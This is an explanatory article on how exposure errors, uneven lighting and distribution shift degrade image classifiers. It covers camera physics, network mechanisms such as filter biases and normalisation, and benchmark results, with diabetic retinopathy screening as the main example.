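# How exposure and lighting changes cause image classifiers to fail, with diabetic retinopathy screening as the main case

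## What are exposure, illumination and distribution shift?

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories, such as the type of object in a snapshot or the severity of a disease in a medical photograph. Most classifiers today are neural networks, which learn from labelled examples. Their output can change when the same subject appears brighter, darker or unevenly lit, even where a person would put both pictures in the same category. In medicine, such an error can leave a patient untreated. This risk applies to screening for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can end in blindness, because neural networks now grade photographs of the retina to decide who should see a specialist.

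### Exposure and stops

Exposure is the amount of light a camera records for an image. It depends on the brightness of the scene and on three camera settings. Shutter speed is the time for which the sensor collects light, so 1/250 of a second lets in twice as much as 1/500. Aperture is the width of the lens opening. Photographers give it as an f-number, N, which is the focal length of the lens divided by the diameter of the opening; a smaller N therefore means a wider opening, and the light reaching the sensor varies as 1/N². ISO is a gain that multiplies the sensor's signal. Strictly speaking it adds no light, but the picture comes out brighter, so it makes sense to count it with the other two. For a fixed scene, with S for the ISO number and t for the exposure time,

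recorded level ∝ S × t / N²

Photographers measure changes in exposure in stops. One stop is a doubling or halving of the light. A change of e stops multiplies the recorded light by 2 to the power e, so adding three stops gives eight times the light and removing two gives a quarter of it. Opening the lens from f/16 to f/5.6 adds three stops, and shortening the shutter time from 1/125 to 1/1000 of a second removes three, so together they leave the exposure unchanged.

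Shutter speed, aperture and ISO affect more than brightness, so a dark photograph from a real camera is rarely just a dimmer copy of a good one. *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution* (Baek, Park and colleagues) lists the side effects of each setting: a slow shutter blurs anything that moves, a wide aperture keeps a narrower range of distances in focus, and a high ISO can bring noise, meaning random variation in the pixel values. Some noise comes from the light itself, which arrives in discrete photons. *Mobile Computational Photography* (Delbracio, Kelly and colleagues, 2021) explains that a dim exposure therefore has a poor ratio of signal to noise, and that raising the ISO amplifies the signal and the noise together.

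Most cameras set the exposure automatically. Common methods use the average brightness of the scene and the gap between its brightest and darkest parts. Manufacturers designed auto-exposure for human viewers, and Baek and colleagues point out that the settings people prefer may not be the ones with which a network performs best.

### From light to pixel value

A sensor is a grid of cells that turn light into electrical charge. The camera records each cell's charge as a whole number, typically with 10 to 14 bits, which allows 1,024 to 16,384 levels. *Image color correction, enhancement, and editing* (2021) notes that these raw values are linear in the light received. One extra stop therefore doubles them, apart from the black level, a small offset that is present even in total darkness.

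The raw numbers then pass through a series of steps. *NeRF in the Dark* (2021), a paper on reconstructing scenes from noisy raw photographs, spells out one version. Its software takes a raw value z, subtracts the black level b and divides by the distance to the white level w:

x = (z − b) / (w − b)

It then corrects the colours, rescales the brightness and clips the result, so that anything above 1 becomes 1 and anything below 0 becomes 0. In a conventional camera a tone curve follows and then rounding to 8 bits, a sequence that *FreqAdapt* (2026), a paper on detecting objects in raw images, also describes. Eight bits give 256 possible values, from 0 for black to 255 for the maximum. Leaving colour aside, a simple model of the stored pixel value p after a change of e stops is

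p = round(255 × g(clip(2^e × x)))

where g is the tone curve. Its purpose is to space the stored values roughly as people perceive brightness, which in practice gives more of the 256 levels to the shadows. A common approximation is g(x) = x^(1/2.2). The table applies it to a grey patch that starts at 18% of the maximum.

| Change in exposure | Light, as a share of the maximum | Stored value (0–255) |
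|---|---|---|
| −2 stops | 0.045 | 62 |
| −1 stop | 0.09 | 85 |
| none | 0.18 | 117 |
| +1 stop | 0.36 | 160 |
| +2 stops | 0.72 | 220 |
| +3 stops | 1.44, clipped to 1 | 255 |

Doubling the light doesn't double the stored value. At the top of the range, differences disappear. Two neighbouring patches at 0.6 and 0.9 are easy to tell apart, but one more stop of exposure pushes both past 1, and the file stores 255 for each. This is called clipping, and no later editing of that file can recover the difference. Underexposure reduces differences more gradually. A spot at 0.15 on a background of 0.18 is stored as 108 against 117, a gap of nine levels. Three stops down, the values are 42 and 45, and noise can easily hide a gap of three.

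Real cameras are more complicated than this formula. Delbracio and colleagues describe proprietary colour adjustments and tone curves that each manufacturer tunes to its own preferences, and the order of the processing steps varies between designs. So a researcher who has only the stored file can't reproduce exactly what the camera would have recorded at another exposure.

### Uneven illumination

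A change of exposure multiplies the light at every pixel by the same factor. Illumination, the light falling on the subject, need not be so uniform. A lamp to one side brightens half a face and leaves the other half in shadow. In that case the factor depends on position:

x′(u, v) = m(u, v) × x(u, v)

Here u and v are the pixel's coordinates, and m is a map of light strength. A global change of exposure is the special case in which m is the same everywhere.

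Lenses also make images unevenly bright. Even when a camera photographs an evenly lit wall, less light reaches the edges of the sensor than the centre. Manufacturers measure this fall-off in the factory, and the camera multiplies each image by a correcting mask. This works because the fall-off is much the same in every picture, whereas the effect of a badly placed lamp varies. Changing the exposure can't correct uneven lighting either, because brightening the dark side by two stops brightens the other side equally and may clip it. Retinal cameras, which light the inside of the eye through the pupil, have their own forms of uneven lighting.

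### How a network learns to classify

Many image classifiers are convolutional neural networks. Their basic part is a filter, a small grid of numbers called weights, perhaps three by three. The network slides the filter across the image, and at each position it multiplies the nine pixel values underneath by the nine weights and adds up the results. The sum is large where the image matches the filter's pattern, which might be an edge or a small dark spot. The first layer applies many filters, each followed by a simple non-linear step. The next layer applies more filters to the first layer's output, so deeper layers respond to larger and more complicated patterns. The last layer produces a score for each category, and the network's answer is the category with the highest score.

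A network learns its weights through training, which usually starts from random weights or from those of a network already trained on other images. A program runs a labelled image through the network, computes a loss (a number that grows as the answer gets worse), and slightly adjusts every weight to reduce it. It repeats this many times over the whole training set. The developers then measure the network's accuracy, which is the share of images it labels correctly, on a test set of labelled images that were not used in training. Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, notes that researchers typically assume the test images come from the same distribution as the training images. If every photograph in both sets was well exposed, the accuracy figure doesn't show how well the network labels dark ones.

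### Diabetic retinopathy and its grades

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, caused mainly by high blood sugar. Small blood vessels leak or become blocked. In the advanced form, abnormal new vessels grow and can bleed or scar the retina. According to *Diabetic retinopathy screening* (2020), a guide from the World Health Organization's European office, the disease occurs in about a third of people with diabetes, and about 950,000 people in the WHO European Region have impaired vision or blindness because of it.

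The disease often causes no symptoms until late, so screening programmes check people with diabetes who have noticed nothing wrong. Doctors can then treat the dangerous cases, usually with a laser or injections into the eye, before sight is lost. England screened about 2.8 million people in 2018/19. After seven years of screening there, a review found that, for the first time in five decades, the disease was not the most common cause of blindness among people of working age. WHO calls this compelling evidence for screening with timely treatment, though better diabetes care over the same period may also have helped.

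Screening usually relies on fundus photographs, which are colour photographs of the retina taken through the pupil. A grader searches them for lesions:

- **Microaneurysms** are tiny sacs that bulge from the smallest vessels. They look like small red dots and are the earliest sign on the scale.
- **Haemorrhages** are bleeds within the retina, which appear as dark red dots and blots.
- **Exudates** are small white or yellowish deposits of fat that leaking vessels leave behind.

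Graders also look for cotton wool spots, which are fluffy white patches where nerve fibres are damaged, and for changes in the blood vessels.

The usual scale dates from a workshop of 30 leading ophthalmologists in April 2002. The American Academy of Ophthalmology (AAO) says the older research scale had too many levels and rules for everyday practice. The 2002 scale has five grades, which machine-learning researchers number from 0 to 4.

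| Grade | Name | Findings |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No apparent retinopathy | No abnormalities |
| 1 | Mild non-proliferative | Microaneurysms only |
| 2 | Moderate non-proliferative | Microaneurysms and other signs, such as haemorrhages, exudates or cotton wool spots, but less than grade 3 |
| 3 | Severe non-proliferative | Any of: 20 or more haemorrhages in each quarter of the retina; beaded veins in two quarters; abnormal small vessels within the retina in one quarter |
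| 4 | Proliferative | Abnormal new vessels, or bleeding either into the gel that fills the eye or between that gel and the retina |

Diabetic macular oedema, which is swelling at the centre of the retina, has a separate scale because it can appear at any grade of retinopathy. Referable diabetic retinopathy means disease severe enough to send the patient to a specialist, usually grade 2 or above, although programmes set different thresholds. A few small red dots can be the only difference between grades 0 and 1, so a modest loss of contrast could plausibly change the grade.

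### Sensitivity, specificity and AUC

Accuracy is a poor measure of screening when most people don't need referral. WHO gives an illustrative population in which, of every 1,000 people screened, 150 have mild retinopathy, 60 moderate, 20 severe and 10 proliferative. If people with grade 2 (moderate) retinopathy or worse are referred, 90 people need a specialist and 910 do not. A program that referred nobody would be 91% accurate but would miss all 90 people who need a specialist.

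Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test correctly flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test correctly clears. The program that finds nobody has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of zero. A classifier with 90% for both would find 81 of the 90 patients, miss 9 and send 91 people to a specialist unnecessarily. Its accuracy is 90%, lower than that of the program that finds nobody. The misses, or false negatives, are the more serious errors, because WHO puts the risk of severe vision impairment within two years at about 40% for a patient with untreated proliferative disease, and appropriate treatment halves that risk.

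Most classifiers give a score rather than a yes or no, and the programme refers everyone whose score is above a chosen threshold. A lower threshold catches more disease but causes more false alarms. Plotting sensitivity against the false alarm rate (1 − specificity) at every threshold gives a curve, and the area under it (the AUC) summarises performance across all thresholds in one number. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. Ties aside, the AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen image with disease scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it.

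The AUC therefore depends only on how the images rank, so a classifier can fail without its AUC changing. If dark photographs lower every score by the same amount, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but some patients with disease now score below the clinic's fixed threshold and are sent home.

### Distribution shift and three ways to test it

A distribution shift is a difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it is used on. One occurs, for example, when a network trained on well-lit photographs is given dim ones. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) call shifts natural if they occur in datasets that "rely only on unmodified images", and synthetic if researchers modify existing images specifically to test robustness. They list lighting conditions among the natural variations.

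Taori and colleagues file adversarial examples under synthetic shift, since these too are edited images. Modas treats them separately, and for exposure the separation is useful because an adversarial change depends on the particular model under test. In the standard version, an attacker looks for the small change δ to an image x with true label y that makes the model's loss L as large as possible:

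maximise L(x + δ, y), with the size of δ at most ε

An exposure attack searches over changes of brightness instead of arbitrary changes to pixels.

Researchers can study exposure with real photographs, synthetic corruptions or attacks, and each method measures something different. Photographs straight from a camera show how much accuracy a model loses under real lighting, including the noise and blur that come with it, but it can be hard to separate the effect of light from other differences between two sets of pictures. Baek and colleagues partly solved this problem by displaying the same pictures on a screen in a dark room and re-photographing them with different lamps and camera settings. A synthetic corruption isolates brightness, because the researcher adds a known amount to a stored image and measures how far accuracy falls. However, the camera has already applied a tone curve to the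 stored pixels, clipped them and rounded them. An attack shows whether any change within a given limit can make the model fail. It doesn't show how often that change would occur in a clinic, so an attack's success rate is not an error rate for patients.

Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 models trained to recognise everyday objects in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and found that robustness to synthetic shifts predicted robustness to natural ones weakly at best. Those models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model which stays accurate when software brightens an image will also stay accurate when the camera is badly set.

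They also warn against comparing models by their accuracy on shifted images alone. In their example, one model scores 80% on the standard test and 75% on the shifted one, while another scores 90% and 76%. The second is still slightly more accurate under the shift, but it lost 14 points where the first lost 5. To avoid rating a model as more robust merely because it was more accurate to begin with, they take its accuracy on the shifted images and subtract what ordinary models with the same standard accuracy typically reach on them. They call the difference effective robustness.

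## Why does a change of brightness alter a network's answer?

A change of brightness can make a classifier fail in two ways. It can erase the difference between a lesion and its surroundings in the stored file, in which case the patient needs another photograph. Or it can preserve that difference but make it larger or smaller, so that filters tuned to well-exposed images no longer respond to it as they did in training. A better network could learn to handle this second kind of change.

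### Lost evidence

A microaneurysm might have a pixel value of 100 on retina at 120. If these values are treated as linear for simplicity, one extra stop of exposure raises them to 200 and 240, and the lesion stands out more. An extra 1.5 stops multiplies the light by about 2.83, which would give 283 and 339, but both values clip to 255 and the lesion disappears. The loss happens within a narrow range, between about 1.1 stops, where the retina reaches 255, and about 1.35 stops, where the lesion does too.

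If the photograph is instead three stops too dark, the values are 12.5 and 15, a gap of 2.5 levels, and whether the lesion can still be detected depends on noise. If a pixel collects N photons on average, the actual count varies with a standard deviation of √N. Suppose each level stands for ten photons. At the original exposure, the lesion and the retina collect 1,000 and 1,200 photons per pixel, a gap of 200, while the typical random difference is √2,200, or 47. Three stops down, they collect 125 and 150, a gap of 25, while the typical random difference is 17. The ratio of gap to noise has fallen from 4.3 to 1.5. If a lesion covers nine pixels, the network can average nine readings, which triples the ratio, so the smallest lesions are lost first.

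The camera adds noise of its own. *Seeing into Darkness* (2016) lists a false signal that builds up even without light, errors in reading out each pixel (read noise), and fixed differences between pixels. *Deep Bilateral Retinex for Low-Light Image Enhancement* (2020) reports that photon noise dominates in bright regions and read noise in dark ones. Read noise doesn't decrease as the light dims. *Image Classification in the Dark using Quanta Image Sensors* (2020) puts it at more than two electrons per pixel for a high-end camera, which matters little when a pixel detects 150 photons but is a serious problem when it detects three.

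*Machine vision with small numbers of detected photons per inference* (2026) simulates the effect of photon noise alone on small pictures of clothing in ten categories. With a million detected photons, the simulated picture looks identical to the original. Accuracy collapses as the count drops, and at the lowest counts people can't name the garment either. The paper concludes that no classifier could identify the clothing in these images. It supports this claim with a convincing argument from photon statistics, but only the fall in accuracy was measured.

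Noise can also add false features to an image. *Getting to Know Low-light Images with The Exclusively Dark Dataset* (2018) found that in real low-light photographs, software missed some objects because noise acted as extra features, and others because the contrast was too low for it to extract any features. In a retinal photograph, a speck of noise could plausibly be mistaken for a small red dot, so a dark photograph may cause false alarms as well as misses.

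### Unfamiliar evidence

A three-by-three filter that responds to dark spots might have a centre weight of −1 and eight surrounding weights of 1/8, so that the weights sum to zero. Its response to plain retina is then 0 at any brightness. Over a microaneurysm one pixel wide, with a brightness of 100 at the centre and 120 around it, the response is 120 − 100 = 20. A typical layer then adds a bias, a fixed number learned in training, and replaces any negative result with zero. With a bias of −15, the output is 20 − 15 = 5. The bias acts as a threshold that stops faint texture from counting as a lesion.

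The response scales with exposure but the bias does not. At half the exposure the response is 60 − 50 = 10, the sum is −5, and the output is 0. For a change of e stops, as long as nothing clips,

output = max(0, 20 × 2^e − 15)

| Change in exposure | Lesion | Retina | Filter response | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −3 stops | 12.5 | 15 | 2.5 | 0 |
| −1 stop | 50 | 60 | 10 | 0 |
| none | 100 | 120 | 20 | 5 |
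| +1 stop | 200 | 240 | 40 | 25 |
| +1.5 stops | 255 | 255 | 0 | 0 |

The filter outputs zero at both −1 stop and +1.5 stops. Doubling the pixel values would restore the lesion in the darker image but not in the clipped one. Underexposure of 0.42 of a stop is enough to reduce the filter's output to zero. The filter also outputs zero for healthy retina, so later layers receive the same signal from it as they would if the lesion were absent.

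The tone curve in a real photograph reduces this effect but doesn't remove it. With the approximation x^(1/2.2), one stop changes stored values by a factor of about 1.37 instead of 2. If 100 and 120 are stored values, underexposure by one stop lowers the response to 14.6, still just below the threshold. If a program instead adds 30 to every pixel, the values become 130 and 150 and the response is still 20. A test that adds brightness can therefore leave this filter's response unchanged, even though a real exposure error would push it below the threshold.

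The explanation so far is a derivation, and a real network has thousands of filters with different thresholds. Geng, Ye and colleagues (2022) tested the mechanism directly in *Scalar Invariant Networks with Zero Bias*. They first proved that multiplying every pixel by the same positive number s can't change the answer of a network without biases. Each filter response is also multiplied by s, as is every later result, including the category scores, so the highest score stays the highest. They then trained matched networks with and without biases and multiplied the test images by smaller and smaller numbers. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

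| Test images | Biases | Original | × 0.25 | × 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing, 10 categories) | yes | 89.1 | 67.1 | 12.5 |
| | no | 89.0 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| CIFAR-100 (small photographs, 100 categories) | yes | 67.6 | 19.9 | 1.7 |
| | no | 67.3 | 67.3 | 67.3 |
| ImageNet (photographs, 1,000 categories) | yes | 75.4 | 66.7 | 21.8 |
| | no | 73.8 | 73.8 | 73.8 |

This is good evidence that biases can cause the failure. On ImageNet, removing them lowered accuracy on normal images by 1.6 points. But the darkening was artificial. The bias-free networks kept their accuracy even when pixel values were multiplied by 0.0001, which reduces the brightest possible pixel to 0.03. An 8-bit file would record that as 0, so the test images can't have been rounded to whole levels. They also had no added noise, so they kept all the information in the originals. A real camera would have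 lost most of it. The darkening was also more severe than the multipliers suggest, because under the approximate tone curve, a quarter of the stored value corresponds to a drop of about 4.4 stops, not two.

Geng and colleagues also trained networks with biases on darkened images. These networks roughly matched the bias-free ones down to a multiplier of 0.01, which suggests that the original networks had never learned to use faint signals. In *Convolutional networks and learning invariant to homogeneous multiplicative scalings* (2015), Tygert, Szlam and colleagues had already proposed building in tolerance to scaling with a final classification stage whose output stays the same when its input is multiplied by a constant. *Normalization Equivariance for Arbitrary Backbones, with Application to Image Denoising* (2026) identified the same causes in networks that remove noise from images, namely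 biases and normalisation layers that add a shift.

### What normalisation layers do

Many networks contain batch normalisation layers, which look as if they should solve the problem. During training, such a layer takes one filter's responses z to a batch of images, subtracts their mean μ, divides by their standard deviation σ, and applies a learned scale γ and shift β:

output = γ × (z − μ) / σ + β

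In use, the layer normally applies values of μ and σ stored from training, so that the answer for one photograph doesn't depend on the others in the batch. With μ and σ fixed, the formula multiplies z by one constant and adds another, as an extra weight and bias would. If the layer instead recalculated μ and σ for a batch in which every image was equally dark, z, μ and σ would all shrink by the same factor and the output would not change.

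In the dark-spot example, the filter's mean response over many images is close to zero because its weights sum to zero. Suppose that σ is 5, γ is 1 and β is −3. At the original exposure, the filter's response is 20 and the layer's output is 20/5 − 3 = 1. At half exposure, the response is 10 and the output is 10/5 − 3 = −1, which the next step turns into 0. The layer has recreated the threshold of 15. If the layer recalculated σ from equally dark images, it would get 2.5, and the output would again be 10/2.5 − 3 = 1.

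Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, found that stored values cause errors under image corruption in general. They used ImageNet-C, a benchmark that applies 15 kinds of synthetic corruption to ImageNet photographs. The further a corruption moved a network's internal responses from their usual mean and spread, the more errors the network made. For ResNet-50, a widely used network, replacing the stored values with ones calculated from the corrupted images reduced the error score from 76.7 to 62.2, on a scale where AlexNet, an older network, scores 100. A version that calculates its normalisation from each image separately scored 72.4.

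Those scores are averages over noise, blur, weather effects and other corruptions, and the evidence for brightness alone is much weaker. *Dynamic Batch Norm Statistics Update for Natural Robustness* (2023) reports that updating the stored values improved accuracy on almost every corruption but barely changed it on brightness. One possible reason is that the benchmark's brightness corruption adds to pixel values, which doesn't change the output of a zero-sum filter. Another is that brightness was the mildest of the 15 corruptions, at least for AlexNet, so there was less accuracy to recover. Either way, the claim that stored statistics make a network fail under a real exposure error still rests mostly on theoretical derivation.

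Per-image normalisation tackles the problem before the network sees the picture. The software subtracts the image's own mean from every pixel and divides by the image's own standard deviation. If a change of exposure multiplies every pixel by k, then

(kx − kμ) / (kσ) = (x − μ) / σ

and the network receives exactly the same input as before. This also works after the approximate tone curve, since that turns one multiplication into another. The usual preparation of ImageNet photographs does not have this effect, because it subtracts and divides by constants that are the same for every image.

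Per-image normalisation would therefore correct a uniform exposure error, provided that little clipping or noise comes with it. It can't restore clipped detail, and like a higher ISO it amplifies noise along with the signal. It also doesn't correct uneven illumination. If one side of the retina receives a quarter of the light, a lesion that differs from its surroundings by 20 levels on the brighter side would differ by 5 on the darker side, and dividing the whole image by one number preserves that four-to-one ratio. The mean and standard deviation also depend on what is in the picture as well as on the light, so a large pale area of exudates would change the normalised values everywhere else.

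### Comparisons with human vision

Early comparisons varied contrast rather than exposure. Lowering the contrast moves every pixel towards mid-grey. At 50% contrast, the dark-spot filter's response halves, as it does when linear pixel values are recorded with one stop less light. But lowering the contrast hardly changes the picture's average brightness.

In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017), people and two of the three networks tested, VGG-16 and GoogLeNet, named 91–94% of objects correctly at full contrast. As contrast fell, GoogLeNet and AlexNet lost accuracy faster than people, while VGG-16 did about as well as people or better. All three networks increasingly gave the same few answers, whereas people still spread theirs across the 16 categories. In *How is Contrast Encoded in Deep Neural Networks?* (2018), Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner tested eight networks on 50,000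 ImageNet photographs. Four largely kept their accuracy down to 40% contrast, as people do, and one of these, Inception-V3, did so down to 15%. The other four lost accuracy quickly.

VGG-16 has biases but was one of the tolerant networks, so biases make failure more likely but not certain. Akbarinia and Gegenfurtner found that the four tolerant networks had at least two layers of filters before the first pooling step, which shrinks the image by keeping the largest value in each small area. The other four had only one, and they suggest that the extra early layers reduce the effect of changes in contrast. The eight networks differed in many other ways, so this is little more than a correlation.

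Newer models still have difficulty with dark detail. *Do computer vision foundation models learn the low-level characteristics of the human visual system?* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the internal responses of 45 networks, all trained on large image collections, differed between faint striped patterns and plain grey. Every network became less sensitive as the patterns got darker, and sensitivity fell faster than it does in people. The patterns contained no noise and the input was not rounded to 8 bits, so no detail was lost before it reached the networks. Cai, Yin and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that the networks were unfamiliar with dark detail because their training photographs were mostly well exposed and held little information in dark areas.

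Most low-light experiments change brightness and noise together, so they can't separate the two causes. For example, *Low-Light Enhancement Effect on Classification and Detection* (2024) attributes a loss of accuracy on dark images to both without testing them separately. In *DarkQA*, Park, Ha and colleagues (2025) separated them by darkening each of 3,911 pictures of rooms by 2, 4, 6, 7.5 and 9 stops, once with simulated sensor noise and once without. They then put about 9,400 questions to vision-language models, which answer questions about images in words. Darkening alone reduced accuracy, and noise reduced it further. However, even the noise-free images lose some information at the strongest darkening levels. After nine stops, the approximate tone curve puts pure white at about 15, so an 8-bit file has only 16 levels left for the whole picture.

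Park and colleagues also compared a model with people on open-ended questions about the same kind of scene. At 7.5 stops, with noise, OpenAI's GPT-4o fell from 75.0 to 66.8, while people fell from 85.1 to 50.7. The result with striped patterns seems to show the opposite, but its human figures describe eyes looking at real dim light, to which they can adapt. A person looking at a nearly black picture on a screen probably can't see differences that are still present in the file. Some of GPT-4o's score may also come from guessing, because on the multiple-choice questions a text-only model beat some of the vision-language models at the darkest level. Still, a photograph too dark for a person to make out may contain detail that a network can use.

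One model, LLaVA-OneVision, makes errors like those of the silenced filter. When Park and colleagues asked it whether an object was present in the darkest images, it missed 89% of the objects that were there and reported only 5% of the absent ones as present. It also answered "black" to 88% of questions about colour, although black was correct for 15%. If a retinal classifier behaved the same way, most of its errors in dark images would be missed disease.

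## How much accuracy do classifiers of everyday photographs lose?

Measured losses range from almost nothing to about four-fifths of a classifier's accuracy, depending on the model, how many stops the exposure is off, and whether the researchers edited stored pictures or used a camera. Tests with edited pictures came first, and they suggest that brightness changes are a much smaller problem than the camera tests do.

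### Edited photographs

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies each of 15 corruptions at five levels of severity. Two directly concern light. The brightness corruption lightens pictures at every severity, and the contrast corruption pulls pixel values towards the picture's average. None of the 15 darkens a picture the way underexposure does, although one adds the kind of noise that appears in low light.

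The benchmark scores a model's errors relative to AlexNet's. If E₁ to E₅ are the error rates at the five severities,

corruption error = 100 × (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅ for the model) / (the same sum for AlexNet)

ResNet-50 scored 57 for brightness and 71 for contrast. Each score is ResNet-50's error rate as a percentage of AlexNet's on photographs altered in the same way, so it doesn't show how much accuracy ResNet-50 lost. On unaltered photographs, ResNet-50 was wrong 23.9% of the time and AlexNet 43.5%, a ratio of 55%. Extra brightness left this ratio almost unchanged. Lower contrast raised it to 71%, because it increased ResNet-50's error rate by a larger factor than AlexNet's.

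Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also report a relative score, calculated after subtracting each model's error rate on unaltered pictures from its error rate on corrupted ones. Averaged over all the corruptions, this score hardly changed between AlexNet and the ResNets. The newer networks made fewer errors on corrupted pictures mainly because they were more accurate in general.

A companion benchmark, ImageNet-P, tests whether small changes to an image alter a network's answer. It contains sequences of more than 30 frames, and in the brightness sequences each frame differs slightly from the one before. The score is how often the network's top answer changes between neighbouring frames, whether or not either answer is right. Hendrycks and Dietterich found networks surprisingly unstable on the benchmark as a whole. Temel and colleagues made other corrupted datasets for recognising objects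 and traffic signs. One, CURE-OR, treats underexposure and overexposure as separate conditions, which ImageNet-C does not.

Brightness edits seem to reduce accuracy less in stronger models. *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for methods that adjust a model's internal representations, tested CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, on ImageNet-C corruptions. For the two concepts it examined, only two kinds of noise lowered accuracy consistently, one from the third level of severity and the other from the fourth. Two concepts are limited evidence, and the benchmark left out the highest severity because it often hid the object completely. CLIP dates from 2021, so newer models may well do better.

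### Photographs of a screen

Baek and colleagues used a real camera to make their dataset, ImageNet-ES (2024), which consists of 202,000 photographs of 2,000 ImageNet pictures, ten from each of 200 categories. They showed the pictures on a 55-inch television in a room lined with blackout fabric and photographed them from a metre away, with two ceiling lamps either on or off. In each lighting condition, the camera took five auto-exposure shots of each picture and one shot at each of many manual settings.

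The accuracy figures come from a test set of 1,000 pictures with 27 manual camera settings. The settings are every combination of three ISO values (250, 2,000 and 16,000), three shutter speeds (1/4, 1/60 and 1/1000 of a second) and three apertures (f/5, f/9 and f/16). They span about 17 stops from darkest to brightest. Baek and colleagues chose them to cover the camera's range evenly, so an average over all 27 doesn't estimate the accuracy lost in ordinary use.

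The table gives the percentage of correct answers for six of the models. "Best setting" is the single combination of lamps and manual setting at which a model scored highest.

| Model | Original pictures | Best setting | Auto-exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.3 | 80.1 | 32.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 87.6 | 83.3 | 41.1 |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.3 | 86.8 | 62.0 |
| SwinV2-B | 92.0 | 89.0 | 60.1 |
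| OpenCLIP-h | 94.7 | 94.7 | 79.1 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 94.2 | 84.3 |

Photographing a screen lowers accuracy somewhat at any exposure, and the best-setting column gives a rough measure of that loss. ResNet-50 lost 6.2 points between the original pictures and its best setting, and a further 47.9 points under auto-exposure. For DINOv2-g the two losses were 0.5 and 9.9 points. Most of the loss therefore came from the exposure, not the screen. The measure is rough partly because Baek and colleagues found the best of 54 conditions by checking the answers on the test pictures, which makes the best-setting accuracy slightly too high. But the settings are more than a stop apart in each control, so a better one may lie between them.

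The largest models were the most robust. DINOv2-g has 1.1 billion weights and was trained on 142 million pictures, and OpenCLIP-h was trained on about two billion captioned pictures. But size alone doesn't explain the ranking, since EfficientNet-B3, with 12 million weights, did far better under auto-exposure than ResNet-152, with 60 million. The models also differ in design and training data, so it's unclear from this comparison whether size, design or training data matters most.

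### How far off can the exposure be?

Baek and colleagues also published the accuracy at every manual setting. Applying the formula for recorded light (ISO × time / f-number²) to those settings shows how accuracy changes with exposure. The next table covers only photographs taken with the lamps off and gives exposure in stops from ResNet-50's best setting, which was ISO 250, 1/4 of a second and f/16.

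| Stops from ResNet-50's best | ResNet-50 | DINOv2-g |
|---|---|---|
| −8.0 | 0.7 | 26.4 |
| −4.6 | 50.5 | 90.5 |
| −2.2 | 76.7 | 93.8 |
| 0 | 80.1 | 94.2 |
| +2.1 | 73.1 | 94.0 |
| +3.0 | 62.4 | 93.1 |
| +4.7 | 31.0 | 83.9 |
| +6.0 | 14.1 | 61.9 |
| +9.4 | 1.6 | 7.0 |

Both networks lose little accuracy under moderate exposure errors, then fail quickly as the errors grow. Within two stops of its best setting, ResNet-50 never scored below 68.8%. DINOv2-g stayed above 90% at every setting from 4.6 stops under to 3.7 stops over. At three stops over, ResNet-50 had already lost 18 points, and much of that loss must come from failing to use information that the pictures still contained, since DINOv2-g could still classify them. Both networks fail at nine stops over, as expected when clipping has removed most of the picture.

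Comparing the settings also roughly separates the effect of darkness from that of noise. ResNet-50 scored 50.5% at −4.6 stops with ISO 250, but only 21.8% at −5.0 stops when the camera collected a tenth as much light and amplified it eight times as much. The small difference in exposure can't easily explain a fall of 29 points, so noise probably caused most of it. Noise mattered much less when the picture was well exposed. ResNet-50 still scored 76.9% at ISO 16,000, where the camera collected about one seventy-ninth of the light that it did at the best setting.

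### Why auto-exposure did so badly

ResNet-50 scored lower with auto-exposure than with most of the manual settings. Baek and colleagues attribute this to auto-exposure being designed for human viewers. They give examples of photographs that score well although people find them hard to interpret, and of attractive photographs that score badly.

The test room may be a simpler explanation for much of the loss. The camera measured the brightness of the whole frame, which showed a bright picture in a blacked-out room. Exposing such a scene for average brightness will overexpose the picture.

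The results fit this explanation closely. With the lamps off, all eleven models scored within three points of the same accuracy under auto-exposure as at a single manual setting, 4.7 stops brighter than ResNet-50's best. ResNet-50 scored 30.0% under auto-exposure and 31.0% at that setting, and DINOv2-g scored 83.1% and 83.9%. Underexposure fits the results much less well. At the dark settings where ResNet-50 falls to about 30%, EfficientNet-B0 would be expected to score only in the thirties, but it scored 49.0% under auto-exposure. Switching on the lamps, which made the surroundings less dark, raised ResNet-50's auto-exposure score by 4.4 points.

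This is inferred from the scores, not measured from the photographs. If it is right, overexposure by nearly five stops caused the fall from 86.3% to 32.2%. The result shows that a camera working as designed can badly overexpose a bright subject on a dark background, but it doesn't show how much accuracy is lost to auto-exposure in an evenly lit scene.

### Photographs of prints

A television produces its own light, so the lamps in the room hardly change how the picture looks. ResNet-50 averaged 50.2% across the manual settings whether the lamps were on or off. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, replaced the screen with prints, which are visible only by reflected light. They printed the 1,000 test pictures on A4 sheets of PVC and photographed each from 28 centimetres away under six lighting conditions: both lamps, only the left or only the right,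 each at full or half strength. They took five auto-exposure shots and 27 with manual settings of each print under each condition, so the dataset, ImageNet-ES Diverse, has 192,000 photographs.

Accuracy fell much further than it had with the screen.

| Model | Original pictures | Auto-exposure | One fixed setting | At least one of 27 settings correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0 | 17.6 | 38.2 | 63.1 |
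| EfficientNet-B3 | 88.1 | 33.6 | 57.2 | 75.8 |
| SwinV2-B | 91.9 | 30.8 | 53.6 | 74.6 |
| OpenCLIP-h | 94.9 | 45.5 | 74.6 | 87.9 |
| DINOv2-g | 94.7 | 62.8 | 82.5 | 92.8 |

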